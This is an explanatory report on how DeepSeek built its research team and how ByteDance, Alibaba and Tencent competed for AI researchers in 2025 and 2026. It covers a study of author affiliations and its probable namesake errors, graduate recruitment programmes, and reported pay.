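# China's AI talent competition after DeepSeek, 2025

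## Who built DeepSeek, by its founder's account and by author records

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek develops foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products, and releases them as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In January 2025 it released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best American models, on reasoning tests. Commentators credited the result to a young team trained in China, and over the following months ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies competed harder for such researchers.

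Developers make such models in two stages. In pre-training, which accounts for most of the cost, a model learns from vast amounts of data; post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour. In December 2024, DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which lowers computing costs. DeepSeek then produced R1 by post-training with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at about $6 million. Zegart and Johnston (2025) report in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17 percent of its market value on the news, or about $600 billion. They add that experts put the true computing cost far higher.

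DeepSeek's largest rivals in China belong to internet companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a team called Seed that builds the foundation models behind its Doubao assistant. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and Tencent the Hunyuan models. Several start-ups, including Zhipu AI, also train large models. Alibaba's models come closest to DeepSeek's in reach. According to a Stanford count reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, most of the adapted models that developers uploaded to the sharing site Hugging Face from January 2025 were based on an Alibaba or DeepSeek model.

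These companies had noticed DeepSeek well before R1. In May 2024 it released V2, which cost about one-seventieth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their own prices. This prompted a long interview with Liang in July 2024, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer said that many Chinese model companies were obsessed with hiring from overseas. ChinaTalk's editors also wrote that other laboratories had splurged on returnees, meaning Chinese researchers who had studied or worked abroad and come back. Neither gives figures, so their remarks are better evidence of a common opinion in the industry than of a measured hiring pattern.

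### Liang's account of his hiring

A year earlier, in May 2023, Lily Yu of the Chinese business publication Waves had asked Liang whether he would recruit from overseas laboratories such as those of OpenAI and Facebook, where investors believed the best people were. He answered that experienced hires make sense for short-term goals, but that basic skills, creativity and passion matter more in the long term, and that China has plenty of candidates with these qualities. At High-Flyer, he said, recent graduates and people one or two years out of university filled most of the core technical posts. The company gave experience little weight even in sales, though it did not deliberately avoid experienced people. One of its two best salespeople had previously exported German machinery, and the other had written software for a securities firm.

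In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder told Waves that the people behind V2 were mostly fresh graduates of top universities, PhD students in their fourth or fifth year, and some who had graduated a few years before. He said none had come back from overseas. He conceded that the world's fifty best specialists might not be in China, but said perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself.

DeepSeek had no departments and generally did not fix roles in advance. People chose problems that interested them and recruited one another. Anyone could run an experiment on the company's computing cluster without asking permission, and management stepped in only to give more resources to ideas that had shown promise. Few start-ups could have afforded this. High-Flyer had accumulated some 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by 2021, before most Chinese companies saw a reason to, and it paid for DeepSeek's research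 without outside investors.

Liang's argument that inexperienced people suit such work starts from what he thought was wrong with Chinese AI. Most companies took the published design of Llama, Meta's open model, and built applications on top. He estimated that the best Chinese models needed about four times the computing power of the best foreign ones. Weaker design and training methods doubled the requirement, and learning less from the same data doubled it again. Copying could not close that gap, and American export controls made it hard to buy enough extra chips to compensate. Somebody had to change the design itself and risk months of failure. Liang thought experience could get in the way of this. He told Yu that experienced people say without hesitation how a thing should be done, while beginners try repeatedly, think it through and find a solution that fits the case.

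His example was multi-head latent attention, the main novelty in V2. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it, and it uses a lot of memory. A young researcher at DeepSeek had surveyed how attention designs were evolving and decided to try an alternative. The company formed a team that spent months making it work. The new design needed only 5 to 13 percent as much memory as the usual one. An AI researcher outside DeepSeek told Waves that most companies would have stopped such a project at the proposal stage for lack of confidence.

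Both interviews predate R1, so Liang was not explaining its success in hindsight. But he was describing his company to people he hoped to hire, and one young researcher's successful idea gives little indication of how many others failed. He also told Yu that outsiders could not easily copy the method, because a company that hires beginners has to judge their potential and help them grow. He expected to keep the team and its accumulated know-how. Much of that know-how is what practitioners call a training recipe: which data to mix, how large to make the model, what order to take the steps in, and which failures to expect.

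Liang's words also need careful reading, because a fifth-year doctoral student at Tsinghua or Peking University is young and has never held a job, but may have spent five years on research and published much of it. "Young", "inexperienced" and "domestically trained" (having studied and worked only at institutions in China) are three separate properties, but public discussion of DeepSeek has often treated them as one. Other employers were looking for such people too. ByteDance opened Top Seed, its programme for new PhD graduates and research interns, the same month DeepSeek released V2.

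### Counting the authors

In April 2025 Amy Zegart, a senior fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, and Emerson Johnston, a Stanford master's student, published the first large check of this account. They collected the names of all 223 authors from the five main papers DeepSeek had released since January 2024, ending with the R1 paper. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications that groups papers into author profiles and records the institution given on each paper. They found profiles for 211 people, 201 of which listed at least one institution. They then put the institutions in date order to trace each person's career.

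Of the 201 authors, 111 (55 percent) had only ever listed Chinese institutions, and all but four had listed one at some time. Forty-nine, about a quarter, had listed a US affiliation. It lasted a single year for 31 of them, two to four years for nine, and five or more years for nine. In 2025, 171 of the 201 were at institutions in China and 15 were at institutions in the United States.

In June 2026, the two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution (2026) that adds DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 and V4, bringing the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 people with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers in China, a share that had barely changed. The number with any US affiliation rose to 80.

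The records support Liang's main point. Most of his researchers came up through Chinese institutions, and this changed little as the company grew. There is less support for his stronger claim that the V2 team had no returnees. Zegart and Johnston identified 31 people who had signed all five papers, including V2, and called them the Key Team. Of the 28 with known affiliations, half are recorded as having spent part of their careers outside China. Either Liang spoke loosely or many of those recorded periods abroad never happened, and there is reason to suspect the latter.

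Affiliations are also an imperfect measure of training. A researcher who earned a master's degree abroad but published nothing there counts as domestic, and one who wrote a single paper during a short visit abroad counts as international. The people without usable records probably also differ from the rest. The ten whose profiles listed no institution averaged 4.4 publications and 8.6 citations, and Zegart and Johnston reasonably assumed they were beginners. In the 2026 figures, 85 of the 356 authors have no known affiliation. If they too are mostly newcomers, the published percentages mainly describe the company's more established researchers.

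### "Not so green after all"

Zegart and Johnston also concluded that DeepSeek's talent was "not so green after all". They had no ages or graduation dates, so they relied on citations (how often other papers refer to a person's work) and two measures derived from them, the h-index and the i10-index. A researcher has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each. The i10-index is the number of a researcher's papers with at least ten citations. They compared DeepSeek's researchers with the 265 people listed on OpenAI's system card for o1.

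| Group | People | Mean citations | Median citations | Median h-index | Median i10-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All profiled DeepSeek authors | 211 | 1,059 | 249 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek Key Team | 31 | 1,554 | 501 | 10 | 11 |
| OpenAI o1 authors | 265 | 4,403 | 338 | 6 | 4 |

The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median o1 author, and the two groups' other medians differ by a single point. Only the Key Team is clearly ahead. But its 31 members had been at DeepSeek long enough to sign every paper, and Zegart and Johnston compared them with OpenAI's entire list, including newcomers. A fair test would compare them with a core group from OpenAI. On the study's web page, Zegart and Johnston write that the Key Team's average of over 1,500 citations debunks the story of inexperienced talent. The team's median is a third of that average and is a better guide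 to an ordinary member.

Citations also measure something other than experience. Everyone in the Key Team collects the citations to all five DeepSeek papers, so part of their standing comes from the very success it is supposed to explain. The 2026 figures make this plain. In about a year the median for the whole pool rose from 249 to 681, although the company had added well over a hundred authors, and the Hoover Institution attributes the rise in part to the speed with which other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. (The update also gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700, where the 2025 paper has 501.)

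DeepSeek's papers credit many people besides researchers. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 30 worked in data annotation, labelling and checking the material models learn from, and 17 in business and compliance. DeepSeek's first paper named at least 40 of the 223 people in the study as business, compliance, annotation or design staff, not as authors. The median DeepSeek author in the study has 24 publications. That is a lot for a pool of recent graduates, annotators and office staff, since the non-researchers would be expected to have published little or nothing and to lower the median.

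### Namesakes

One explanation is that some of the publications belong to other people. Chinese names written with different characters can look identical in the Latin alphabet, so thousands of researchers can share a spelling. The essay *The myth of the academic superstar* describes a "Y Wang" with affiliations at more than 500 universities in nearly 100 countries, and shows that full names such as Yang Wang don't reliably distinguish researchers either. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) compared OpenAlex profiles with publication lists that AI agents with web search had compiled for 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They judged OpenAlex's precision, the share of papers in a profile that belong to the person, "not high", and attributed this to scholars with identical names.

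Several of the people Zegart and Johnston name look like cases of this. Among the nine with long stays in the United States, they cite Minghua Zhang, with more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York. Stony Brook University's *Minghua Zhang* profiles a climate scientist who arrived there in 1988 and became dean of its school of marine and atmospheric sciences. Dunaief reports in *SBU's Minghua Zhang fine-tunes climate model for Southern Great Plains* that he also spent a sabbatical year in China working on climate models, which fits the back-and-forth path in the study. He is very unlikely to have worked on DeepSeek's language models as well.

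Author records list eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the optics society Optica for Zhenda Xie, a member of the Key Team. A physicist of that name did work at UCLA and was a corresponding author of *Harnessing high-dimensional hyperentanglement through a biphoton frequency comb* (2015), a quantum optics experiment. But the Key Team member is more likely the Zhenda Xie who was at Tsinghua University in Beijing and led the work on *SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a method for training image-recognition models. A user of the same name belongs to DeepSeek's organisation on Hugging Face. The third long-stay researcher in the study is listed only as "B. Zhang".

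Liang's own career is the easiest to check. Zegart and Johnston describe a career in which he moved from China to the United States and back twice. According to ChinaTalk's translation, his background has always been entirely local, and he studied at Zhejiang University. Yu wrote in an earlier profile that he went from there to a cheap rented flat in Chengdu and then into finance. At least one other Wenfeng Liang, a mechanical engineer in Shenyang, publishes research. *A Review on Optoelectrokinetics-Based Manipulation and Fabrication of Micro/Nanomaterials* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists him as lead author. It is unknown whether his papers or someone else's were included in the founder's author record.

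The study's list of US institutions supports the same conclusion. It includes Boston Children's Hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, Pfizer, FuelCell Energy and Zero to Three, a charity for infants and toddlers. The study also places two members of the Key Team, Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang, among those who went to the United States and stayed, although both had signed every paper DeepSeek published. The update's Key Team has 31 members who signed all seven papers. They must also have signed the first five, so they should be the same 31 people as in the original study. Yet the number with purely Chinese records fell from 14 in 2025 to ten in 2026. A few people may have acquired a foreign affiliation within the year, but a change in the database is a simpler explanation.

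If OpenAlex did merge namesakes, its records overstate foreign experience. Merging two people's profiles adds institutions and never removes any, so it can make a researcher who never left China look like a returnee, but not the reverse. The true share of domestically trained staff would then be above 55 percent, and the true number with US experience below 49. The records of the 31 people with exactly one year in the United States are especially doubtful, since a single paper by a namesake could produce them. Merging also adds publications and citations, which makes the team look more experienced than it was. Correcting for it would therefore strengthen Liang's account of a home-grown staff and weaken the case against his account of a young one. OpenAI's list must contain merged profiles too, but probably fewer, because nearly everyone on DeepSeek's list has a Chinese name.

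Other mistakes have the opposite effect and can hide a foreign stay. This can happen when OpenAlex splits one person's papers between two profiles, as Zhao and Chen found for 87 of their 900 Chinese scholars, or when the search picks out the wrong person and that person never left China. Zhao and Chen also found that OpenAlex recovers over 90 percent of papers in information and electronics, the field nearest to AI, so missing papers are probably the smaller problem for DeepSeek's staff.

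Zegart and Johnston do not discuss researchers who share a name in the 2025 paper, though they carefully reconcile small differences between versions of the R1 author list. Their policy brief, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Stanford HAI, 2025), published the following month, repeats that most of those with US experience returned to China to work on AI, which cannot be true of a climate scientist. The summary of the 2026 update mentions a stricter rule for including authors, but not how the researchers told people with the same name apart. Newspapers repeated the findings as given. The Washington Times (2025), for example, reported that DeepSeek's rise came from home-grown researchers. No critic seems to have publicly checked the names.

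For a few of the Key Team, personal pages are a better source than the database. *Deli Chen* lists two degrees from Peking University, the second finished in 2021, then two years of language research at Tencent's WeChat before Chen joined DeepSeek in 2023. He closely fits Liang's description of a young local researcher, except that he had first trained at a rival. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek has used on nearly all its models. According to *Junxiao Song*, a page on his former supervisor's website, he completed his doctorate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2015, nine years before V2 came out. Whether he counts as domestically trained depends on whether one counts Hong Kong. Zegart and Johnston's only foreign entry for him is South Korea.

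## What the companies' recruitment programmes offered

Recruitment pages and announcements show whom a company invited to apply, what criteria it claimed to use, and sometimes how many people it wanted. They rarely show whom it hired or what it paid, and an employer has an incentive to make the work sound freer than it is. But versions of ByteDance's pages survive from before and after R1, and Alibaba and Tencent had comparable programmes years earlier. This makes it possible to check whether the companies adopted DeepSeek's way of hiring in 2025 or already used much of it.

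### Top Seed

ByteDance began Top Seed in May 2024, eight months before R1, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Seed Edge, Doubling Down on AGI Research*. The programme offered full-time posts to people finishing a PhD within a set twelve-month period, and research internships to students still at university. Seed opened applications for interns in March 2025 and began recruiting for the 2026 class on 27 April. In *字节启动2026届Top Seed校招 计划招募约30位大模型顶尖人才*, Xinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese news site Huanqiu that Seed wanted about 30 new PhDs. It hoped to find people in the top 5 percent of the field.

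For that class, ByteDance asked on its *Top Seed Talent Program* page for technical conviction, curiosity and strong research ability. Applicants could show research ability through good papers or significant open-source work. They could come from any academic background but needed deep expertise in some area of AI. The company said past achievements were necessary and that it valued research potential equally. But an unnamed person familiar with the programme told Huanqiu that passion and an interest in the essence of the technology counted for more than past results. These conditions fit the senior doctoral students Liang said he had hired.

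ByteDance promised interns the same access and resources as full-time staff, and pay far above the industry average. They could choose their own topics and work remotely or jointly with their universities, and ByteDance said it encouraged them to publish their findings. Access to computing power was probably a large part of the attraction, since few university groups can afford to train large models. One intern on the page had spent three years with the team by 2025, so at least some of these long internships began before Top Seed.

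ByteDance had a second programme for new PhDs, called Soaring Star, and divided research subjects between the two. Top Seed covered language models, speech, vision, model architecture, computing infrastructure and world models, which learn to represent how an environment behaves. Soaring Star covered AI applications, search, recommendation, advertising, hardware, privacy and AI safety. Under the rules ByteDance published in early 2025, Top Seed took applications all year but limited each person to one, while Soaring Star allowed two. Applying to either programme did not affect an application through the ordinary campus route.

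The criteria did not favour people trained in China. ByteDance recruited for Top Seed worldwide, and the early 2025 page lists twelve researchers recruits might work with. Five of them, including the heads of speech, vision and audio generation, took doctorates in the United States, Singapore or Australia. The other seven list only Chinese degrees, including the leaders of pre-training, post-training and language-model research. ByteDance chose whom to display, so the twelve are not a random sample of its staff, but people educated in China were clearly leading its core language-model work by then.

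### The page before and after R1

The oldest surviving version of the Top Seed page is undated, but its contents suggest that it is from 2024. It credits one researcher with 11,000 citations, while the early 2025 version gives 15,000. In the older version, ByteDance already valued an applicant's "inherent brilliance" above experience and achievements, although it also asked for a proven record in research, engineering or open-source work. The company promised that short-term metrics would not compromise long-term goals, that recruits could steer key research projects, and that future mentors would interview applicants in person.

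ByteDance's wording shifted slightly in 2025, from valuing brilliance above achievements to valuing potential and achievements equally. This is the opposite of what we would expect if R1 had persuaded the company that promise matters more than a record. Small differences in the English text of an advertisement deserve little weight, though, and the Chinese report of April 2025 puts more emphasis on potential. ByteDance already preferred promise before R1, but it could still have taken that preference from DeepSeek, because Liang had described how he hired in an interview a year before Top Seed began.

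The research topics changed more than the criteria. In early 2025 ByteDance's language-model list included interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), truthfulness, and models that learn by playing against themselves. For the 2026 class it dropped these headings and added coding agents, very long tasks, memory and mathematics, as well as new sections on natural science and robotics. Most AI laboratories were moving towards agents at the time, so DeepSeek's influence is hard to see here too.

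### Seed Edge

ByteDance announced Seed Edge, a programme for long-term, uncertain research, on 23 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek released R1. Three days is very little time to plan a research programme, although the timing makes it look like a response. ByteDance's launch announcement, *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025), cited OpenAI's o1 as the reason to study reasoning further and did not mention DeepSeek.

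The five initial directions were reasoning, perception, the joint design of models and hardware, new ways of learning, and what to scale up next after pre-training and longer reasoning. ByteDance's very ambitious goals included finding alternatives to next-token prediction, the standard task in pre-training, and to back-propagation, the way nearly all neural networks learn from their errors. It offered staff dedicated computing resources and long-term evaluation. TechNode (2025), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, contrasted this approach with ByteDance's earlier strategy of developing models quickly with fewer resources.

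By late 2026 the terms on ByteDance's *Seed Edge* page were more explicit. Members have no half-yearly reviews or OKRs (objectives and key results, a common system of workplace targets). They work in small, flat groups where anyone can propose a topic. New graduates could join from early on. ByteDance advertised a post in San Jose, California, for people finishing a PhD in 2025 and invited them to bring their own research ideas. Outscal reposted the advertisement as *Research Scientist Graduate (Edge Research Project for General Intelligence)*. It gives a base salary of $194,000 to $355,000 a year, a rare published figure that ByteDance included for pay transparency.

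This is close to Liang's description of DeepSeek. The largest difference is that DeepSeek's staff could use computing power without permission, whereas Seed Edge allocates it by project, so somebody has to approve each project. Liang was also describing his whole company, while ByteDance made an exception for one group. Advertising that group's freedom from half-yearly reviews suggests that other staff have them.

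### Older elite schemes

Alibaba and Tencent had been competing for exceptional graduates since long before DeepSeek existed. Alibaba Star, a programme for young researchers, dates from 2011 and has attracted just over 200 people, or about 13 a year, according to Deep News' *Alibaba Launches Global Internship Program for 2027 Graduates*. CnTechPost's *Alibaba kicks off 2027 intern recruitment with heavy focus on AI* (2026) describes the programme as if it were new in March 2026. The 2026 round covered foundation models, their applications, AI infrastructure, industrial AI and computing architecture.

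Tencent had a scheme for top technical graduates around 2022. Its leaflet for students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, *腾讯技术大咖介绍资料（香港科技大学）*, invited recent PhDs and outstanding bachelor's and master's students. The company offered to match them with its best technical teams, pay them very competitively and give them priority for local residence registration, which affects access to public services in Chinese cities.

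By 2025 Tencent's main programme of this kind was Qingyun. Li's *Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance scale up AI hiring to counter US tech blockade* describes it as tailored training for people who will develop foundation models. The 2026 round opened in early June 2025, according to Li's (2025) report for Huanqiu, *腾讯校园招新紧盯AI人才 软件开发、技术研究需求量较大*. In August Tencent added a trainee scheme for AI product managers, an upgrade of an older one.

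Tencent also recruited through a contest. In June 2025, its advertising platform invited teams to build an algorithm that recommends several kinds of content, such as text and images. EyeShenzhen (2025) reported that Tencent offered a first prize of 2 million yuan and guaranteed full-time jobs to every member of the top ten teams. A contest tests ability directly and gives newcomers a fairer chance than judging them by their publications would, but it tests only the kind of problem the company sets.

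Alibaba International, the group's overseas shopping business, launched Bravo 102 on 8 April 2025. According to TechNode, candidates who passed the interviews could choose their project and team, much as DeepSeek's staff chose their work. But the company wanted models for online shopping, and many of its campus recruits would never train a foundation model. Pandaily's *Alibaba International Launches AI Talent Recruitment Blitz to Power Global Growth* reports that more than 80 percent of the unit's campus posts for 2026 were AI-related, ranging from language-model engineering to product management and data operations.

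### Mass internships

The yearly internship drives, which newspapers often mention alongside the elite programmes, are much larger. On 27 February 2025 Alibaba opened more than 3,000 internships to students graduating between November 2025 and October 2026. *阿里巴巴2026届春招启动 AI相关岗位占比近五成* (Bochan, 2025) reports that nearly half were AI-related, including about 65 percent of those at the mapping business Amap and over 80 percent of those at Alibaba Cloud. As part of this drive, Alibaba Cloud and Tongyi Lab, which develops Qwen, continued AI Clouder, a programme that let new graduates work on large language models.

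On 17 April Tencent announced 28,000 internships over three years, 10,000 of them in 2025. In China Daily, Tencent's chief talent officer, Xu Dan, called it the company's largest employment expansion for graduates. Roughly 60 percent of the internships are technical, a category that includes cloud computing, game engines and digital content as well as AI. The first of the two Li articles, published by DIGITIMES Asia, overstated both the number of jobs and the share in AI when it reported 28,000 "new roles", more than 60 percent of them in AI.

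In March 2024, Tencent offered more than 5,000 summer internships, over 60 percent of them in technology (Wang, 2024, *Tencent offers over 5,000 summer intern jobs*). By 2025 the number of places had roughly doubled, though the 2025 figure may also include internships outside the summer, and the technical share had stayed about the same.

Competition over AI was only one motive for the recruitment drives. *Tencent launches its largest campus hiring campaign* (Cheng, 2025) reported that China expected a record 12.22 million university graduates in 2025, and that Tencent's head of recruitment, Luo Haibo, spoke of a responsibility to create jobs. Three ministries issued a circular on expanding employment in the same month as Tencent's announcement, according to *Tech firms ramp up AI talent recruitment* (Fan, 2025). Record drives also predate DeepSeek, such as the one for the 2022 class described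 in Alizila's *Alibaba Launches its Largest College Campus Recruitment Drive Ever in China*.

| Company | Programme | Start | Whom it sought | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Alibaba Star | 2011 | Exceptional young researchers | Just over 200 recruits by March 2026 |
| ByteDance | Top Seed | May 2024 | New PhDs and research interns | About 30 PhDs for the 2026 class |
| ByteDance | Seed Edge | January 2025 | Researchers for long-term projects, including new PhDs | Not announced |
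| Alibaba | Spring internships | February 2025 | Students, nearly half for AI-related posts | Over 3,000 |
| Alibaba International | Bravo 102 | April 2025 | New graduates, mostly for AI-related posts | Not announced |
| Tencent | Three-year internship plan | April 2025 | Students, about 60 percent for technical posts | 28,000, including 10,000 in 2025 |
| Tencent | Qingyun, 2026 round | June 2025 | Future foundation-model developers | Not announced |
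| ByteDance | Seed campus recruitment, 2027 class | April 2026 | Bachelor's, master's and PhD graduates | About 100 |

Except for Alibaba Star's, these figures are the number of people each programme sought to recruit. Companies announce openings far more readily than they report how many people accepted offers or how many interns stayed on.

### From researchers to people who can apply models

On 1 April 2026 Seed merged Top Seed into a general programme for graduates who want to work on foundation models. Seed planned to hire about 100 people worldwide from the 2027 class, Xinyue (2026) reported in *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才*. Some could receive Doubao shares, notional stock for staff in ByteDance's AI businesses. ByteDance (2026) listed workplaces in four Chinese cities, Singapore, San Jose and Seattle.

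That is more than three times the previous year's 30, but the two figures count different things. The 30 were all PhDs entering through Top Seed, while the later figure includes people with bachelor's and master's degrees, and by then Seed had put all its campus hiring for foundation models under one heading. Seed's intake probably grew, but these figures don't show by how much.

On the new programme's page, *Foundation Model Campus Recruitment*, ByteDance described "prioritizing talent potential over experience" as a long-held principle. But its offer had become less like DeepSeek's. ByteDance no longer promised interns a free choice of topic or encouraged them to publish. It now asked for willingness to collaborate, saying that making models larger is a joint engineering effort, and advertised work on search, memory and the personality of its models. Seed Edge kept the freer terms. In July,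 ByteDance began inviting 100 scientists and doctoral interns from other fields to work with Seed for about six months, according to ITHome's *字节跳动启动Seed STEM科学家计划，邀请100位学者推动AI加速科学发现* (2026). Applicants did not have to be young, and established academics were eligible.

Other employers were also looking beyond model researchers by then. AI-related posts made up over 80 percent of Alibaba's internships in March 2026, up from nearly 50 percent a year earlier. Some of that increase may be due to relabelling, since the seven new job categories included "AI site reliability engineer", a version of an existing job keeping online services running. Baidu offered over 5,000 internships that month and classed more than 90 percent as closely tied to AI. Tencent's notice for 2026 again offered over 10,000 places, to students at every degree level and in fields from design to marketing. Together with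 the 10,000 planned for 2025, that would leave fewer than 8,000 of the promised 28,000 for the third year.

In August, Global Times' *Chinese tech giants widen AI talent hunt* (2026) quoted analysts who said companies were seeking people who could combine AI with engineering, product development or industry knowledge. ByteDance's general campus drive that month included new posts for AI agent developers, according to Eastmoney's *字节跳动开启2027届校招，重点扩充AI相关人才储备* (2026). Seed was still hiring specialists in small numbers. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that in October Seed set up an Alignment and Preparedness team and began a worldwide search for ten safety researchers.

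## What recruiters, job data and news reports say about pay and job moves

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent rarely publish what they pay AI researchers in China. The available figures come from job sites, headhunters, and employees who spoke to reporters, mostly without giving their full names. These sources report a steep rise in pay, much of it from late 2025 onwards. But companies had been outbidding one another for model researchers since 2023, so high pay alone isn't evidence that DeepSeek caused the rise.

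### Before R1

Baidu released Wenxin, an early Chinese answer to ChatGPT, in March 2023, and rivals soon tried to hire the people who had built it. In *AI人才3次大迁徙* (Xu, 2026), the headhunter Zhao Jie recalls that the word "Wenxin" on a CV was enough to make companies bid against each other. One would offer 2 million yuan, another 3 million and a third 5 million for the same person. A second headhunter, Zhang Yao, said that from mid-2023 ByteDance set practically no limit on hiring foundation-model researchers and asked for Alibaba's and Baidu's teams by name. Both were looking back about three years, so the amounts are rough.

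Top pay had already reached eight figures in yuan before R1. TechNode's *ByteDance recruits Alibaba's large model leader amid dispute* (December 2024) reported that Zhou Chang, the former leader of Alibaba's large-model team, had joined ByteDance on an annual package of at least 10 million yuan, several times his old pay. More than ten colleagues reportedly went with him.

Alibaba's model team was an exception. Zhang told Xu that from 2023 to 2025 the team hired very few experienced outsiders and relied on campus recruitment and internal training. If so, one of DeepSeek's largest rivals was already developing its own young researchers.

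### Pay in 2025

The broadest figures for 2025 come from the networking site Maimai. Liao (2025) reports in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Boosts Campus Hiring by 25%* that large-model algorithm engineers had the highest average advertised pay among common technical jobs in January and February, at 68,051 yuan a month. AI engineers followed at 60,768 yuan and algorithm engineers in general at 52,381. These figures are a useful baseline for later comparisons, but they can show little of R1's effect because it had only just come out. Actual pay may also have differed from advertised pay.

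Pay of 68,051 yuan a month comes to about 817,000 a year. This is close to the estimate from Jason Yang, who heads a Shenzhen recruitment firm and is one of the few headhunters to give his full name and company. In February 2025 he said new PhDs could earn 800,000 to 1 million yuan a year, according to The Star's *China faces talent shortage amid DeepSeek-fuelled AI jobs surge*. The highest offers he had seen were between 10 and 20 million. DeepSeek was advertising up to 110,000 yuan a month for deep learning researchers, or 1.54 million a year, since it pays fourteen monthly salaries. These figures are all well above the 380,000 yuan a year that the job site Glassdoor estimated for an average AI engineer in China.

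By August, Liao was citing reports that Top Seed interns earned 2,000 yuan a day. For 20 working days a month, that is 40,000 yuan, nearly 60 percent of the average monthly pay advertised for a full-time large-model engineer.

### Pay in 2026

In September 2026 the business news site 36Kr published a much more detailed account, 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. It reports that PhD interns in core areas at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could now earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, and that PhD interns had averaged 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier. Twenty days at the lower daily rate come to 100,000 yuan, but the tenfold increase is misleading because the earlier figure is an average for all PhD interns and the later one is for a select group. A fairer comparison is with the Top Seed rate of August 2025, which shows a rise of two and a half times in about a year.

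Above the interns, ordinary model researchers earned 2 to 3 million yuan a year, according to 36Kr. An algorithm engineer at a large company said the minimum such researchers would accept had risen from over 1 million to over 2 million in a year. Top graduates, such as those hired through Top Seed or Alibaba Star, received 5 million or more, and each company had a few dozen of them. One doctoral candidate joining ByteDance had a 6 million package of cash, a bonus, ByteDance options and Doubao shares. A headhunter estimated that 10 to 20 people at each large company earned more than 10 million.

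| Period | Group | Reported pay (yuan) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | Large-model algorithm engineers | 68,051 a month | Maimai job advertisements, in Liao |
| February 2025 | New PhDs in AI | 800,000 to 1 million a year | A named headhunter, in The Star |
| August 2025 | Top Seed interns | 2,000 a day | Earlier reports, in Liao |
| September 2026 | PhD interns in core areas | 5,000 to 6,000 a day | 36Kr, no source named |
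| September 2026 | Ordinary model researchers | Over 2 million a year, from over 1 million in 2025 | One unnamed engineer, in 36Kr |
| September 2026 | Top graduates | 5 million a year or more | 36Kr, with one recruit's package as an example |

Yang was describing PhD graduates in general, while 36Kr was describing the few dozen whom each company wanted most, so the table does not show that new PhDs' pay rose fivefold. The 36Kr article opens with a researcher whose pay tripled from 1 million to 3 million yuan when he changed jobs. His colleagues had guessed a rise of 50 percent, so they evidently did not consider a tripling normal at the time.

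In *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙*, Ren (2026) reports that a headhunter who goes by the name Allen dates the jump in pay to the end of 2025. Allen said a large company then began offering triple pay to core staff at the leading model developers, and one start-up responded by raising its own core people's pay to 10 million yuan or more. Before that, he had considered a package of 4 million yuan high. He now estimates that many core members of Seed, DeepSeek and Kimi (the model team at the start-up Moonshot AI) earn more than 10 million yuan, including options, within three to five years of graduation.

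Headhunters usually earn a percentage of the salary they negotiate, so they benefit when employers believe that everyone else is paying more. Allen's remark that nobody could hire a core DeepSeek researcher for less than 20 million yuan is also a sales pitch. But he and Zhao also made claims that could hurt their business. Allen told Ren that vacancies for general foundation-model work had fallen noticeably in 2026, and that companies that once made offers to middling candidates now paid only for very good ones. Zhao estimated that demand for pre-training staff was 30 to 40 percent below its peak. Pay for the best candidates can rise while the number of jobs falls.

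A single full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing power, according to 36Kr, so someone who knows which approaches have already failed can save a company more than several years of their salary. One headhunter counted only about 200 people in China who could lead pre-training at scale. Candidates sometimes reveal some of their team's training methods in job interviews, before they change jobs.

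### Who changed jobs

In February 2025, The Star said that Luo Fuli, who had helped build DeepSeek's V2, had moved to the phone maker Xiaomi for a reported salary in the tens of millions. Luo did not confirm the move until 12 November. Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team* (2025) dates the reported offer to late 2024, so R1 cannot have prompted it. VnExpress' *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi* adds that neither she nor Xiaomi ever confirmed the offer. The salary may also have been overstated in translation, since a Chinese headline in Tech Buzz China's profile of her (2026) has 千万年薪, which suggests around ten million yuan a year.

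ByteDance made its most senior hire of 2025 from an American company. Wu Yonghui joined its Seed team in February after 17 years at Google, to lead basic research and report directly to the chief executive, according to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025). He later took charge of the whole team. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* links the hire to DeepSeek in its headline. But 36Kr reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, spent eight months persuading Wu to come, so Zhang would have begun around mid-2024, well before DeepSeek released R1.

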